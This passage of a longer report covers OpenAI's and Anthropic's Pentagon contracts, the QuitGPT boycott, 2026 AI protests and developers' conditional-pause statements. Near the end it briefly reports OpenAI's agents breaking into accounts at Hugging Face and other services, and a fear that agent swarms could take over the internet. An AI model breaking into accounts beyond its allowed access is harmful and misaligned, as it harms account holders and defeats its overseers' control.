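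The department initially committed only $1,999,998, about 1% of the contract's maximum, but it expected OpenAI to finish by July 2026. Breaking Defense (2025) pointed out that many large Pentagon technology contracts instead spread their headline sums over several years.

The contract papers came out in September 2026, after The Intercept's lawsuit. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) draws on more than 400 pages, many heavily redacted. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI all agreed to build prototypes that would "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making". They would also brief officials on where AI was heading, and could in return receive briefings on military missions and threats. The Pentagon hoped this exchange would improve the models for intelligence analysis, cybersecurity and autonomous systems.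 The Intercept has been suing OpenAI over copyright since 2024, so it is not a neutral observer, but the quoted terms come from the government's documents.

*The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (The Intercept, 2026) describes an updated version of OpenAI's contract from early 2026, in which the Pentagon asked for models with "minimal refusal rates", meaning models that would rarely turn down a request. OpenAI told The Intercept that the document was a draft and that it had rejected the phrase. A government lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed contract, then withdrew the confirmation. Neither side gave The Intercept the final text, so outsiders can't check OpenAI's account. Even if that account is right, a customer as large as the Pentagon negotiates its own terms, and OpenAI's public usage policy is a poor guide to them.

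### What rivals did, and how OpenAI revised its rules

Other developers relaxed their rules in the same period. In June 2024 Anthropic announced exceptions to its usage policy that let selected government agencies use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence. In November Meta, which had barred military uses of its Llama models, made an exception for US national security agencies and their contractors. Google dropped its pledge on weapons and surveillance in February 2025. By July, xAI, Google and Anthropic had each won a Pentagon contract of up to $200 million, like OpenAI's (Fortune, 2025).

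OpenAI tightened parts of its policy in a later revision. Its *Usage policies* (2025), which took effect on 29 October, banned the development, procurement or use of weapons, including conventional ones. They also banned the automation of high-stakes national security decisions without human review, and use for "national security or intelligence purposes without our review and approval". Under the January 2024 text, an intelligence analyst had been free to open a ChatGPT account without OpenAI's permission.

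I doubt critics deserve much credit for this, though they might claim some because it could look like a partial return of the old ban. By then OpenAI had a government sales business, and a rule that requires every intelligence agency to get the company's approval suits a seller as well as a cautious developer. The policy that took effect in November 2026 goes further in this direction by letting OpenAI grant chosen partners case-by-case exceptions to its prohibitions, with national security given as an example. Prohibitions that OpenAI can waive for its largest customers don't do much to restrain the company, although they still apply to everyone else.

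### Why OpenAI could ignore the criticism

OpenAI could change the rule by itself. No law or enforceable contract required it to keep the ban, and the company had warned in the 2023 version that its policies "may change". Google was just as free to drop the pledge it had made after Project Maven.

The critics also came too late to influence the decision. Google's employees had known that the Maven contract was coming up for renewal, so they could try to change the decision before it was made. OpenAI's critics learned of the new policy after it had taken effect, and there was no large military contract yet for them to oppose. The only project OpenAI would name was its cybersecurity work with DARPA, which was among the least objectionable work it could have done for the Pentagon. OpenAI did not have a contract that mentioned warfighting until 17 months after it deleted the ban.

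Nor could anyone easily sue, because the civilian deaths that Khlaaf feared were still only a prediction.

Customers had more power than they used. Suppose ChatGPT subscribers paying $20 a month, or $240 a year, had wanted to cancel out the 2025 contract. The number who would have had to leave for a year is:

- $200,000,000 ÷ $240 ≈ 833,000 to match the maximum value
- $1,999,998 ÷ $240 ≈ 8,300 to match what the Pentagon committed at the start

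This compares revenue and ignores what OpenAI spends on serving each customer. But 8,300 people is not many for a product with hundreds of millions of users, so the initial payment can't explain why the company resisted pressure. OpenAI probably cared more about later contracts and its standing in Washington. There is no sign that many customers left over the January rewrite. The rewrite did not change the service they were paying for, and nobody had organised a boycott.

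By the time OpenAI dropped the ban, the Defense Department had found more than 180 possible uses for generative AI, according to Kathleen Hicks, then the deputy secretary, although she thought most of the available products were not yet mature enough. In Luders's terms, OpenAI would have lost a large future customer by giving in to the critics, while holding out brought it a few days of bad press. This difference grew as rivals signed up, because a company that restored its ban in 2025 would have left the business to three competitors.

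Even if OpenAI had restored its ban, the Pentagon might still have had access to its models through Microsoft, which was still selling them. Microsoft's *Azure OpenAI Service now authorized for all U.S. Government data classification levels* (2025) announced in April that agencies could use the service even with their most secret data. Critics would also have had to persuade Microsoft, which had been a major defence contractor for years.

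OpenAI's employees had shown their leverage in November 2023, when more than 700 of about 770 threatened to quit unless the board reinstated Sam Altman, whom it had just fired. He was back within days. Seven weeks later, OpenAI dropped its ban on military use. A threat on that scale might well have stopped the change, but the employees had just used their leverage to keep the man responsible for it, and by the time of the Anduril deal they disagreed among themselves about military work.

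Management still paid attention to employees' views. Albergotti (2026) reported in *How OpenAI got comfortable with the Pentagon using ChatGPT* that OpenAI spent months considering whether its employees would accept the deployment of ChatGPT to the military for "all lawful uses". OpenAI announced the deployment in February 2026.

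## February and March 2026: the Pentagon contract and the ChatGPT boycott

On 27 February 2026 OpenAI agreed to supply its models for the Pentagon's classified networks. When it dropped its ban on military use two years earlier, it had offered critics little more than an explanation. This time it renegotiated with the Pentagon within three days and got tighter limits on spying on Americans, but it kept the contract.

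### From Anthropic's refusal to OpenAI's deal

The dispute started with Anthropic, whose Claude was then the only major chatbot approved for classified work, according to SiliconANGLE's *Even as Anthropic moves deeper into enterprise, it hits a wall* (2026). Anthropic accepted most military uses but ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets with no human involved. In January the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, told his department to put "any lawful use" into its AI contracts, which left no room for such exceptions. On Tuesday 24 February he met Anthropic's Dario Amodei and gave him until Friday to accept that wording. Hegseth reportedly said that if Amodei refused, he might label the company a "supply chain risk" or force it to comply under the Defense Production Act. The dates come from a later court opinion, as reported in Bot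 Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

Amodei refused on Thursday 26 February. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions*, he argued that current models were too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons. On surveillance, he thought obeying the law was not enough. American law already lets the government buy records of people's movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could assemble those scattered records into a picture of anyone's life.

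On Friday 27 February, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced the label. Hours later, Sam Altman announced that OpenAI had reached its own agreement. Some reports date the agreement to 28 February because of time zones. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Reaches Agreement With Pentagon to Deploy AI Models* (2026) appeared at 3:12am UTC on the 28th, which was 10:12pm on the 27th in Washington. Reports also give different dates for Anthropic's label because Hegseth announced it on 27 February, made the formal determination on 3 March and notified the company on 4 March.

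Altman was in an awkward position because he had publicly supported Anthropic's stand earlier that week. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman defends decision to strike Pentagon deal*, reported that Altman took questions on X on Saturday night and conceded that the deal "was definitely rushed, and the optics don't look good". He said he had rushed it to calm the fight between the Pentagon and the AI industry. On Monday 2 March he wrote to his staff that the deal "just looked opportunistic and sloppy", and he posted the message on X along with new contract terms. He apologised for the haste and the poor communication, but did not say that OpenAI should have turned the work down.

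### The first terms and the amended ones

OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) includes extracts from the original agreement and the language added on 2 March. "Department of War" is the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department.

| Subject | Agreement of 27 February | After the changes of 2 March |
|---|---|---|
| General permission | "All lawful purposes" | The same |
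| Surveillance of Americans | No "unconstrained monitoring" of their private information | No intentional "domestic surveillance" |
| Personal data bought from companies | No mention | No deliberate tracking or monitoring of Americans with it |
| Military intelligence agencies | Named laws limited intelligence work, but no agency was off limits | No use by agencies such as the NSA without a new agreement |
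| Autonomous weapons | The models may not independently direct them where law or department policy requires human control | The same |
| Technical limits | Models run only in the cloud, with OpenAI's own safeguards | The same |

The line on purchased data was probably the most important change. Suppose an analyst buys phone location records and asks the model to work out who attended a protest and where they live. Under the first version, a government lawyer could argue that records anyone could buy were not "private information", or that the monitoring was not "unconstrained" because the analyst had a supervisor and a written purpose. The amended version forbids deliberately tracking Americans with purchased data, which would make those arguments much harder to sustain.

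OpenAI and the Pentagon both played down the change. OpenAI said it clarified shared principles, and a Pentagon official told Axios that it showed the dispute had never been about mass surveillance. But OpenAI's position had changed. Over the weekend Katrina Mulligan, who runs its national security partnerships, had written, "We can't protect against a government agency buying commercially available datasets." That was technically still true on Monday, since the Pentagon could keep buying the data, but it had now agreed not to use OpenAI's models to track Americans with it.

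The exclusion of the intelligence agencies is harder to assess because neither of the two clauses that OpenAI published on 2 March mentions them. OpenAI wrote only that the department had "affirmed" the exclusion. Nolan (2026), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI is renegotiating with the Pentagon*, reported that Mulligan named three excluded agencies: the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications, the Defense Intelligence Agency, and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which had shown an interest in ChatGPT in 2023.

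### Doubts about "all lawful purposes"

The Pentagon could still use the models for any lawful purpose that the contract did not specifically forbid. Leo Gao, who works on AI safety at OpenAI, had called the original restrictions on that permission "window dressing".

His complaint best fits the weapons clause, because that clause applies only where law or the Pentagon's own policy requires human control. OpenAI said the contract held the Pentagon to its own policies as they stood at the time. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, disagreed. He read the published text as holding the Pentagon to current surveillance law but leaving it free to rewrite its weapons policy. He thought the March wording significantly improved the surveillance terms, and noted that it did not address weapons.

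OpenAI's better argument was that it did not depend on the contract's wording alone. It would run the models in the cloud and use its own software to refuse forbidden requests, and it believed a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on the weapon itself. Mulligan contrasted this with Anthropic, which she said had given the military models with some safeguards removed and relied mainly on its usage policy. She had a point, because a filter can stop a forbidden request immediately, whereas a contract only gives a company grounds to object if it learns of a violation. But outsiders can't inspect the filter, and it may not be able to distinguish foreigners' phone records from Americans'.

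The Intercept's *OpenAI on Surveillance and Autonomous Killings* (2026) focused on the words "intentionally" and "deliberate". When American agencies target foreigners, they also collect Americans' messages, a practice they call "incidental collection" and consider legal. In 2013 James Clapper, then director of national intelligence, told a Senate hearing that the NSA did "not wittingly" collect data on millions of Americans, but documents leaked by Edward Snowden soon showed that it routinely collected such data. An analyst searching purchased data for a foreign suspect might therefore expose many Americans without breaking the new clause.

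Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the Army, doubted that the Pentagon would count building dossiers on citizens from existing databases as "surveillance". He also didn't believe the contract excluded the intelligence agencies, since the military needed their analysis for the war against Iran. Carson was not a neutral critic, because he co-founded a political group that Anthropic partly funds. But Alan Rozenshtein, a former Justice Department lawyer, also thought OpenAI could settle the matter only by releasing the contract. OpenAI said government rules prevented this because the system was classified.

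### The contract since March

OpenAI still had the contract in September 2026. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on 3 March that OpenAI and the Pentagon had agreed on the new language but not formally signed it. In September, OpenAI told The Intercept that its signed agreement ruled out mass domestic surveillance, high-stakes automated decisions and directing autonomous weapons.

The papers The Intercept obtained through its lawsuit include an amendment of 27 February in which censors had blacked out the whole section on "System Oversight". A readable clause provides for OpenAI engineers to help government staff use the system, including at combatant commands, the headquarters that run military operations. OpenAI had publicly presented its engineers as a safeguard. They may be one, but engineers whose job is to make the system useful to a military command are not independent inspectors.

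OpenAI's promise about the NSA also covered less than it might seem to. Poulson found in *OpenAI contract with U.S. Cyber Command went unnoticed* that OpenAI had a separate $3.5 million contract with the military's cyberwarfare branch when it made the promise. Paul Nakasone, a member of OpenAI's board, had previously led both Cyber Command and the NSA.

Anthropic's refusal led to two court cases with opposite results. *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (Kelley, 2026) reported in August that a federal judge in California had found the designation to be unlawful retaliation. But the Pentagon had also designated Anthropic a risk under a second procurement law, and on 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld that designation by two votes to one. The Pentagon could therefore keep removing Claude and barring it from defence work, according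 to *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026). Anthropic said it was considering further review.

### How many people quit ChatGPT

Activists started the QuitGPT boycott in January 2026, before the Pentagon contract. Public records had shown that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave $25 million to MAGA Inc., a fund that supports Trump. TechRadar's *The 'QuitGPT' movement is targeting ChatGPT with a boycott* reported about 17,000 pledges on the campaign's website early on. At that stage, QuitGPT promised to end the boycott once OpenAI's executives stopped donating to Trump, Republicans and the technology industry's political funds. The Pentagon deal gave the campaign a second grievance and far more publicity.

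Farrant reported in *'Cancel ChatGPT'* that the campaign claimed more than 1.5 million people had taken action. That total included people who had cancelled a subscription and people who had only shared a message or signed up on the website. A commenter on the forum post *Bregman makes a strong case for boycotting Chat GPT* noticed that the site seemed to count anyone who ticked any of its boxes, only one of which was for cancelling.

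Most of the 1.5 million were probably not reacting to the Pentagon deal either. The counter apparently stood at 1.2 million while Anthropic was still considering Hegseth's ultimatum, so it rose by about 300,000 in the days that followed. The campaign's total reached 2.5 million about a week after the deal, according to FOX 13 News' *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal* (2026).

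*ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026) provides a more independent measure, using estimates from the analytics firm Sensor Tower. On Saturday 28 February, American uninstalls of ChatGPT were 295% higher than the day before. Lee gave no absolute numbers, so the increase may have involved few people. Daily users in the United States fell 13% that Saturday but were only 2% lower than a week earlier. On Monday, ChatGPT's worldwide daily users rose by 3%.

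Claude gained much more than ChatGPT visibly lost. It reached first place in Apple's US App Store on Saturday, and on Monday it had more US downloads than ChatGPT for the first time. ChatGPT's mobile audience was still 60 times larger than Claude's.

### What the boycott could have cost OpenAI

To get a generous upper estimate, suppose that all 1.5 million participants had paid $20 a month and that all of them cancelled for a year:

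1,500,000 × $20 × 12 = $360 million

*How Many People Does It Take to Kill a ChatGPT?* (Alberto, 2026) put OpenAI's annualised revenue at over $20 billion in late 2025 and its 2026 target at about $30 billion. The table compares that upper estimate with two more plausible ones.

| Assumption | Subscriptions lost | Revenue lost in a year | Share of $20 billion | Share of $30 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
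| Every participant had paid | 1,500,000 | $360 million | 1.8% | 1.2% |
| The organisers' later estimate | 200,000 | $48 million | 0.24% | 0.16% |
| 5% of participants had paid | 75,000 | $18 million | 0.09% | 0.06% |

The 5% figure comes from Alberto and is roughly the share of all ChatGPT users who pay. Boycotters may have been more likely to pay than the average user, since the campaign asked people to cancel subscriptions. The 200,000 figure comes from *Raving Against the Machine*, Psst.org's interview with the organisers, who by then claimed 4.5 million participants. Psst.org, a non-profit that supports whistleblowers in technology, had not verified the 200,000 figure. The organisers also claimed to have cut OpenAI's market value by $1.5 billion, but OpenAI's shares did not trade publicly, so this can only be a calculation.

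The true loss was almost certainly far below $360 million. Many participants had never paid, and some had only shared a post. ChatGPT's share of American mobile chatbot use had already fallen from 69.1% to 45.3% in the year before the boycott took off, so others would have left anyway. Deleting the app does not cancel a subscription, and some people who cancelled will have come back. However, the calculation leaves out more expensive plans, institutional contracts and anyone who cancelled without telling QuitGPT. One supporter at the University of Edinburgh gathered 500 signatures against a contract worth more than $1 million a year, equivalent to over 4,000 ordinary subscriptions.

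When free users leave, OpenAI no longer pays to answer their questions, but it also loses the chance to show them advertisements or sell them a subscription later.

Even the organisers' own estimate of $48 million a year is about half of what OpenAI's 2025 Pentagon contract could bring in, which is at most $100 million a year, so OpenAI could afford the boycott. It may have worried more about the trend, since it was losing market share and investors were watching its growth. But its sales were still growing, and King found that boycotts work better against companies with falling sales.

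In the Irish Examiner article *Quit ChatGPT now, your subscription is bankrolling authoritarianism*, the historian Rutger Bregman, who promoted the boycott, argued that boycotts succeed when they have one clear target and good alternatives. He cited the campaigns against Nestlé in 1977 and Bud Light in 2023. Quitting ChatGPT took ten seconds, he wrote, and other chatbots were just as good. He was right that quitting was easy, but people who switched to Claude were moving to another model with military uses. Amodei, in his statement of refusal, described Claude as "extensively deployed" for work such as intelligence analysis and operational planning.

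### Why OpenAI gave ground

The backlash as a whole almost certainly caused the amendment. Altman said publicly that "there was so much focus on this" that OpenAI wanted to make the point about surveillance especially clear. It is much harder to say which part of the backlash persuaded him, because users were leaving with Claude as a ready alternative, OpenAI's staff were objecting, and Anthropic had just refused similar terms, all within about three days.

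The wording of the amendment is more informative, and suggests that Altman was answering the people who had read the clauses closely, some of whom worked for him. It addressed purchased data, the gap that Amodei had described on 26 February and that Anthropic had reportedly sought a guarantee against in its own talks. QuitGPT had accused OpenAI of accepting "killer robots and mass surveillance", but OpenAI changed nothing about weapons. Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, gave much the same account in TechRadar's *The biggest losers in all of this are everyday people*, saying that over the weekend it became clear that the original language "left legitimate questions unanswered". But the Pentagon may simply have been more willing to compromise on surveillance than on weapons.

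There is good evidence that the staff mattered. Many had signed an open letter supporting Anthropic, and the research scientist Aidan McLaughlin wrote publicly that he did not think "this deal was worth it". Altman shared his admission with employees first. They could also move to Anthropic, which had just turned down the terms they disliked, so a threat to resign was more believable than if every developer had accepted them.

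Staff objections may not have been enough by themselves, though. When Google's staff protested against similar terms later in 2026, management did not change its position. Google faced no consumer boycott on the scale of QuitGPT, but it was also a much larger company with many other businesses, so the comparison can't show that the lost users made the difference.

The Decoder's *After leaks and massive criticism OpenAI adds safeguard clauses to Pentagon contract* credited both staff and departing users for the new clauses. The evidence that users had an influence is mostly timing, because no OpenAI executive is known to have cited cancellations as a reason. OpenAI also announced no further limits on the contract as QuitGPT's count rose from 2.5 million to 4.5 million. That is weak evidence against the boycott's influence, since the count is cumulative and new cancellations may have slowed.

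Claude's success also had more than one cause. Its American downloads jumped 37% on Friday 27 February, and most of that day had passed before Altman announced his deal. News of Anthropic's refusal, rather than anger at OpenAI, must have prompted some of those downloads. ChatGPT's downloads rose 14% the same day, so the dispute probably drew attention to chatbots in general.

OpenAI could also make this concession easily, because Altman could ask the Pentagon for tighter wording with little risk of losing the contract. The Pentagon had just expelled the supplier of the only major chatbot on its classified networks, and Axios reported that the replacement deal seemed to be "on thin ice" unless the two sides dealt with surveillance. In January 2024 OpenAI's critics had been asking it to give up a whole category of customers, and at that time nobody had organised a boycott and no rival had made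 a public refusal.

QuitGPT did not consider the amendment a victory, and its organisers told Psst.org that they would stop only when OpenAI's executives ended their political donations and the company proved that it had refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous weapons. The boycott was still going in June, when Caswell (2026), in *A growing youth movement wants people to delete ChatGPT*, described it as youth-led and growing. QuitGPT also took part in that year's larger street marches.

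## 2026: larger marches, occupations and a new hunger strike

PauseAI's biggest protest of 2025 drew about 60 people. In February 2026 a march in London drew up to 500, and two in San Francisco later that year drew hundreds more. No company is known to have changed its plans in response to any of them. Anthropic delayed its next model in November, but probably for other reasons.

| Date in 2026 | Action | Turnout | Main demand |
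|---|---|---|---|
| February | March in London | Up to 500 | A pause |
| March | March in San Francisco | About 200 | A promise from each company to pause if the others do |
| 11 July | March past the San Francisco offices of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind | About 400 | An end to the race for more powerful AI |
| 10 August | Occupation of the lobby below OpenAI's Washington office | Over 30 | That politicians "Dump Big Tech" |
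| 20 October | Walkout in 50 US cities and campuses | About two dozen at OpenAI in San Francisco | A freeze while Congress writes rules |
| From 23 November | Hunger strike outside Anthropic | One person, with others joining for shorter periods | An end to AI that improves itself |

The July figure is rough because *Photos* (Hunter, 2026) gives only "hundreds". That march was on a Saturday, so it can't have kept many people from their work.

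Campaigners marched again in November. On the 19th, the day Anthropic's shares began trading, police arrested demonstrators at its headquarters (Pho, 2026, *S.F. protesters arrested at Anthropic HQ during IPO day*). The timing made sense for reaching investors, but they had already bought the shares, and the sale was the largest in history.

### Students, unions and opponents of data centres

The August occupation had little to do with the pause movement. *Protesters Arrested After Storming OpenAI Lobbying Office* (Wilkins, 2026) reported that it was organised by QuitGPT, the group behind the ChatGPT boycott, and the Sunrise Movement, a climate group. The students carried signs that read "OpenAI bought my Senator". After two hours, police arrested 13 of them for unlawful entry. In the remarks Wilkins quoted, one organiser, Raya Gupta, did not mention extinction but said her generation had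 no guarantee of jobs after college, clean drinking water or any power in politics.

Irreplaceable, a non-profit that launched in August to "give voice to anxiety and anger about AI" and win federal legislation, organised the October walkout. Its founders include climate activists and leaders of civil rights organisations and national labour unions, according to KQED's *Freeze AI Now* (2026). At OpenAI's office, one sign read "Water For People, Not Data Centers". The speakers included an organiser from Stop the AI Race, which campaigns against the competition between developers.

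This coalition could reach far more places than PauseAI could. If the San Francisco crowd was typical, about 1,200 people took part across the 50 sites, more than twice as many as in the London march. But this total is a guess, because San Francisco may well not have been typical.

Unions could also bring leverage that the earlier campaigners lacked, because their members can stop work, but they haven't yet used it on a frontier developer. A walkout only hurts the employer whose staff walk out, and there is no sign that OpenAI's staff did. Opponents of data centres may have more immediate power, since a developer needs local permission to build and can't easily move a half-finished site.

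The breadth also changed the demands. Irreplaceable wants a freeze, as PauseAI does, but it wants one so that the public and Congress can set rules. A law on jobs or water use might satisfy many of its supporters without slowing the training of any model. A critic of PauseAI had warned of this kind of drift.

That criticism was partly right, but the narrower demand wasn't winning anything either. Elected officials have more reason to listen to unions and students worried about jobs than to a few dozen people citing a forecast. The risk for the pause groups is that Congress passes a law that doesn't restrict frontier training, and most of the coalition then stops campaigning.

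An even odder alliance formed against Anthropic in November. The Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026) announced a joint statement whose signatories included Max Tegmark, the psychologist Steven Pinker, the boycott's promoter Rutger Bregman and Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face. Davis's *A Hunger Strike Against Self-Improving AI Is Happening* (2026) reports that many prominent "accelerationists", who want AI to advance faster, also published criticism of the company. People who want AI to stop and people who want it to speed up can agree that Anthropic has too much political influence, but not on what it should do instead.

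### From "stop" to "stop if the others do"

The San Francisco marchers in March asked for a conditional pause, a promise to pause if all the other leading developers do the same. Michaël Trazzi made much the same demand of Google DeepMind during his hunger strike in September 2025. A conditional pause is a far smaller request than Stop AI's demand that OpenAI close, or the demand in the 2023 letter that everyone stop immediately.

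The new demand addresses the objection Sundar Pichai raised in 2023, because he would have to stop only if his rivals did too. An executive who still refuses can no longer give competition as the reason.

It also costs almost nothing to say yes. In the first payoff example, where each company would rather be ahead than pause together, a company gets 3 by pausing alongside its rival and 4 by continuing alone. A conditional promise therefore costs it 1 if the rival pauses and nothing if the rival continues. Now suppose a company has four rivals, and thinks each has a 30% chance of pausing, independently of the others. The chance that all four pause is

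0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.0081

So the promise has an expected loss of 0.0081, less than a hundredth of the loss from a real pause. Even slightly better press would outweigh that. The chance that all the rivals stop is probably higher than this estimate assumes, because a law or a serious accident might push them to stop at once, but the expected loss would still be small.

A company faces a larger loss from its promise as its rivals stop. Once four of the five companies have stopped, the fifth knows that its promise now applies and that keeping it means taking the full loss of 1. A campaign could easily collect four promises and then find that the last company has a strong reason to refuse.

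Even if all five companies promised to pause once the other four had paused, they could all keep training forever without breaking their promises, because none would have to go first. The promises would have to include a date or take effect as soon as the last company signed, and someone would have to check that each company had really stopped.

The demand can still be useful. If the companies prefer a joint pause, as in the second payoff example, public promises could give each of them enough confidence to stop. Campaigners can also cite those promises later to press a company to keep them, as PauseAI did with Google's testing commitments.

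At Davos in January 2026, before the March protest, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis whether he would support a pause if every other company and country joined, and he said he thought so. Agreeing to a pause on that condition carries very little risk for a chief executive.

### Anthropic's statement of 4 June

On 4 June Anthropic published *When AI builds itself*, the fullest version of this position from any developer. The piece, by Marina Favaro and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, is mostly about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable ones.

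Anthropic had not reached that point, but the authors thought it could come sooner than most institutions were ready for. Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company merged in May. Anthropic also asks each new model to make the same small AI training program run as fast as possible. In May 2025 its model made the program about 3 times faster, and by April 2026 a newer one made it about 52 times faster. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. People were still better at choosing which problems to work on.

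Favaro and Clark wrote that if there were systems that let developers verify that others around the world had stopped, "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause", provided the other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did so too. This is weaker than a promise to pause. The condition also covers laboratories in several countries, so a single Chinese developer that kept going might be enough to free Anthropic to continue.

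Anthropic made a more definite commitment to research verification and help build the systems a pause would need. It also promised to organise discussions with policymakers, researchers and other companies and to publish the results.

Favaro and Clark acknowledged that verification would be hard. They wrote that training runs use general-purpose equipment and are much easier to hide than missile silos, and that whoever cheated might inherit the lead. They noted that arms control took decades to develop and added, "We don't have that long." By Anthropic's own account, then, the condition for its pause may not be met in time.

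They dismissed pausing alone in a single sentence, writing that it was "achievable immediately" but would mainly change which company was in front. This matches what Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said in February, when the company scrapped its promise not to train a model unless it could guarantee adequate safety measures in advance. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement*, quoted him as saying that stopping while competitors pressed ahead "wouldn't actually help anyone".

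The Internet Governance Project, a research group on internet policy, thought Anthropic was working on the wrong problem. It had tried to promote a neutral international body for identifying who was behind cyberattacks, and had found that rival states would not commit to one even when it was clear what to build. It argued that governments would be no more willing to let foreign inspectors look at their best AI hardware, and that nobody could force a large country that cheated to comply. The objection is strong but may be too pessimistic about verification, because states have sometimes accepted inspections that they would have refused before the technology existed.

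The protesters may have influenced the statement. It closely resembles their March demand. Anthropic published it about eleven weeks after the march and almost certainly knew about the demand, which people had chanted in its own city. But Favaro and Clark did not mention any protest, and Hassabis had already endorsed a similar idea in January.

Anthropic had other reasons to publish. Its own figures showed AI speeding up its research. It had confidentially filed for a share sale a week earlier, and Nolan reported that some observers suspected it of stirring up hype. It had also been criticized for dropping its safety pledge in February, and a conditional pause was a way to sound cautious again without restoring the pledge. The protesters may have helped make the conditional wording familiar, but the company would probably have taken much the same position without them.

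The Future of Life Institute welcomed the warning and noted in its *Statement* (2026) that its own 2023 letter had called for a similar pause but "was not heeded."

### What Anthropic did next

Anthropic kept releasing models. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were available by 12 June, the day of the export-control order, and Mythos 5.2 followed in November.

On 10 November, the day after the date on Mythos 5.2's safety report, Anthropic told prospective investors that it had met a threshold in its safety policy for AI that speeds up AI research. Zinner (2026) explains in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that the company meets the threshold if it observes or expects AI to improve at twice the baseline pace (the pace without much help from AI in the research), automated research plausibly accounts for a large part of the increase, and the trend looks likely to accelerate further.

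Anthropic based its decision on what it expected from future models, and did not think Mythos 5.2 had crossed the threshold by itself. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had already calculated from the company's unpublished figures that progress was 1.97 times the baseline. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by mid-July, although most of the researchers involved leaned towards thinking it had not.

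Under the policy, meeting the threshold leads to more monitoring, security research and testing, but not to a pause. The policy also contains stricter recommendations for the whole industry, but Anthropic wrote that it "cannot commit to following" them alone. Five months after saying it would probably pause if everyone else did, the company had concluded that its research was accelerating in the way it had warned about. Its June statement still did not require it to do anything, because no rival had stopped.

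That gap angered Tegmark and his colleagues at the Future of Life Institute in November. He accused Anthropic of warning the public about recursive self-improvement while presenting it to investors as a "competitive advantage". Anthony Aguirre wanted the company to stop the work immediately and push for a law that would make its competitors stop too. His demand is stronger than a conditional pause because Anthropic would have to stop before its competitors did.

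### What the chief executives said in September

Company leaders changed their positions more in one week of September than they had during three years of protests. Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned and warned publicly that AI could destroy humanity. On 12 September, Dario Amodei called for a slowdown, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that "we must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models" (Amodei, 2026).

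*Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that Sam Altman quickly agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and that Elon Musk wrote, "Dario is right." Neither promised to pause if the others did. Musk had a commercial interest in staying on good terms with Amodei, since Anthropic rents data-centre capacity from his company.

Amodei made one promise that didn't depend on rivals, which was to give outside evaluators the kind of access Anthropic's employees have, with offices, badges and company laptops. Altman said OpenAI would do the same. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reported that Altman saw no need to wait for legislation or an exemption from competition law before addressing safety, which weakens one excuse for not coordinating. Although the evaluators would mainly monitor safety practices, having them in every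 laboratory could also provide some of the verification that the organisers of the 2023 letter never had.

Amodei's plan for the hardest step, a "speed limit" on AI that improves itself, relied on agreement between the United States and its adversaries. ABC News listed competition, profit and opposition from President Trump among the obstacles. The venture capitalist Chamath Palihapitiya accused Amodei of trying to concentrate power in Anthropic's hands.

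The timing gives some support for crediting Coxon. His resignation set off what Berkowitz called a surge of public and congressional outrage days before the essay, though Berkowitz also thought the essay was not necessarily a direct response. Amodei's own explanation was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer. He was also alarmed by an incident in which OpenAI's agents had broken into accounts at Hugging Face and other services, and he feared that a swarm of such agents could take over the internet within 6 to 12 months.

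Some of the developers' changes had started even earlier. In August, OpenAI had said it would slow work on its Astra model because of cybersecurity concerns. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were also discussing a common standards body to test models before release. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026), citing CNN, traced those talks to a July essay by Hassabis, well before Coxon resigned.

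If pressure contributed in September, more of it seems to have come from Coxon, a former employee, than from any march. He knew the company from inside, so reporters and senators had reason to take him more seriously than an outside protester.

### The delay of November

On 30 November Anthropic went beyond conditional promises. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed principles for a law and described steps the company was already taking. According to Parekh (2026) in *AI*, Anthropic would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help improve the next one. It would also delay its next model's pretraining by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training.

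| Step | Does it depend on rivals? |
|---|---|
| Pausing frontier training (June) | Yes, all of them must verifiably stop |
| Employee-like access for outside evaluators (September) | No |
| Wait of 14 days before a new model helps to improve the next (November) | No |
| Delay of at least six weeks to the next model (November) | No |
| Wait of 60 to 90 days (November) | Yes, a law would impose it on frontier developers |

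The six-week delay is the closest any leading developer is known to have come to the pause the 2023 letter asked for, though it is only about a quarter as long and covers one company. It also shows that Anthropic can slow down on its own, at least a little.

In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026), who had defended the 2023 letter, was scathing about the 14 days. He thought Amodei had resembled, in the earlier essay, a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 km/h to 50. He now changed the 50 to 85. He optimistically assumed that six more generations of Claude would separate the start of runaway self-improvement from the dangerous stage. Six waits of 14 days would add 84 days, compared with 360 to 540 days for six waits under the proposed law.

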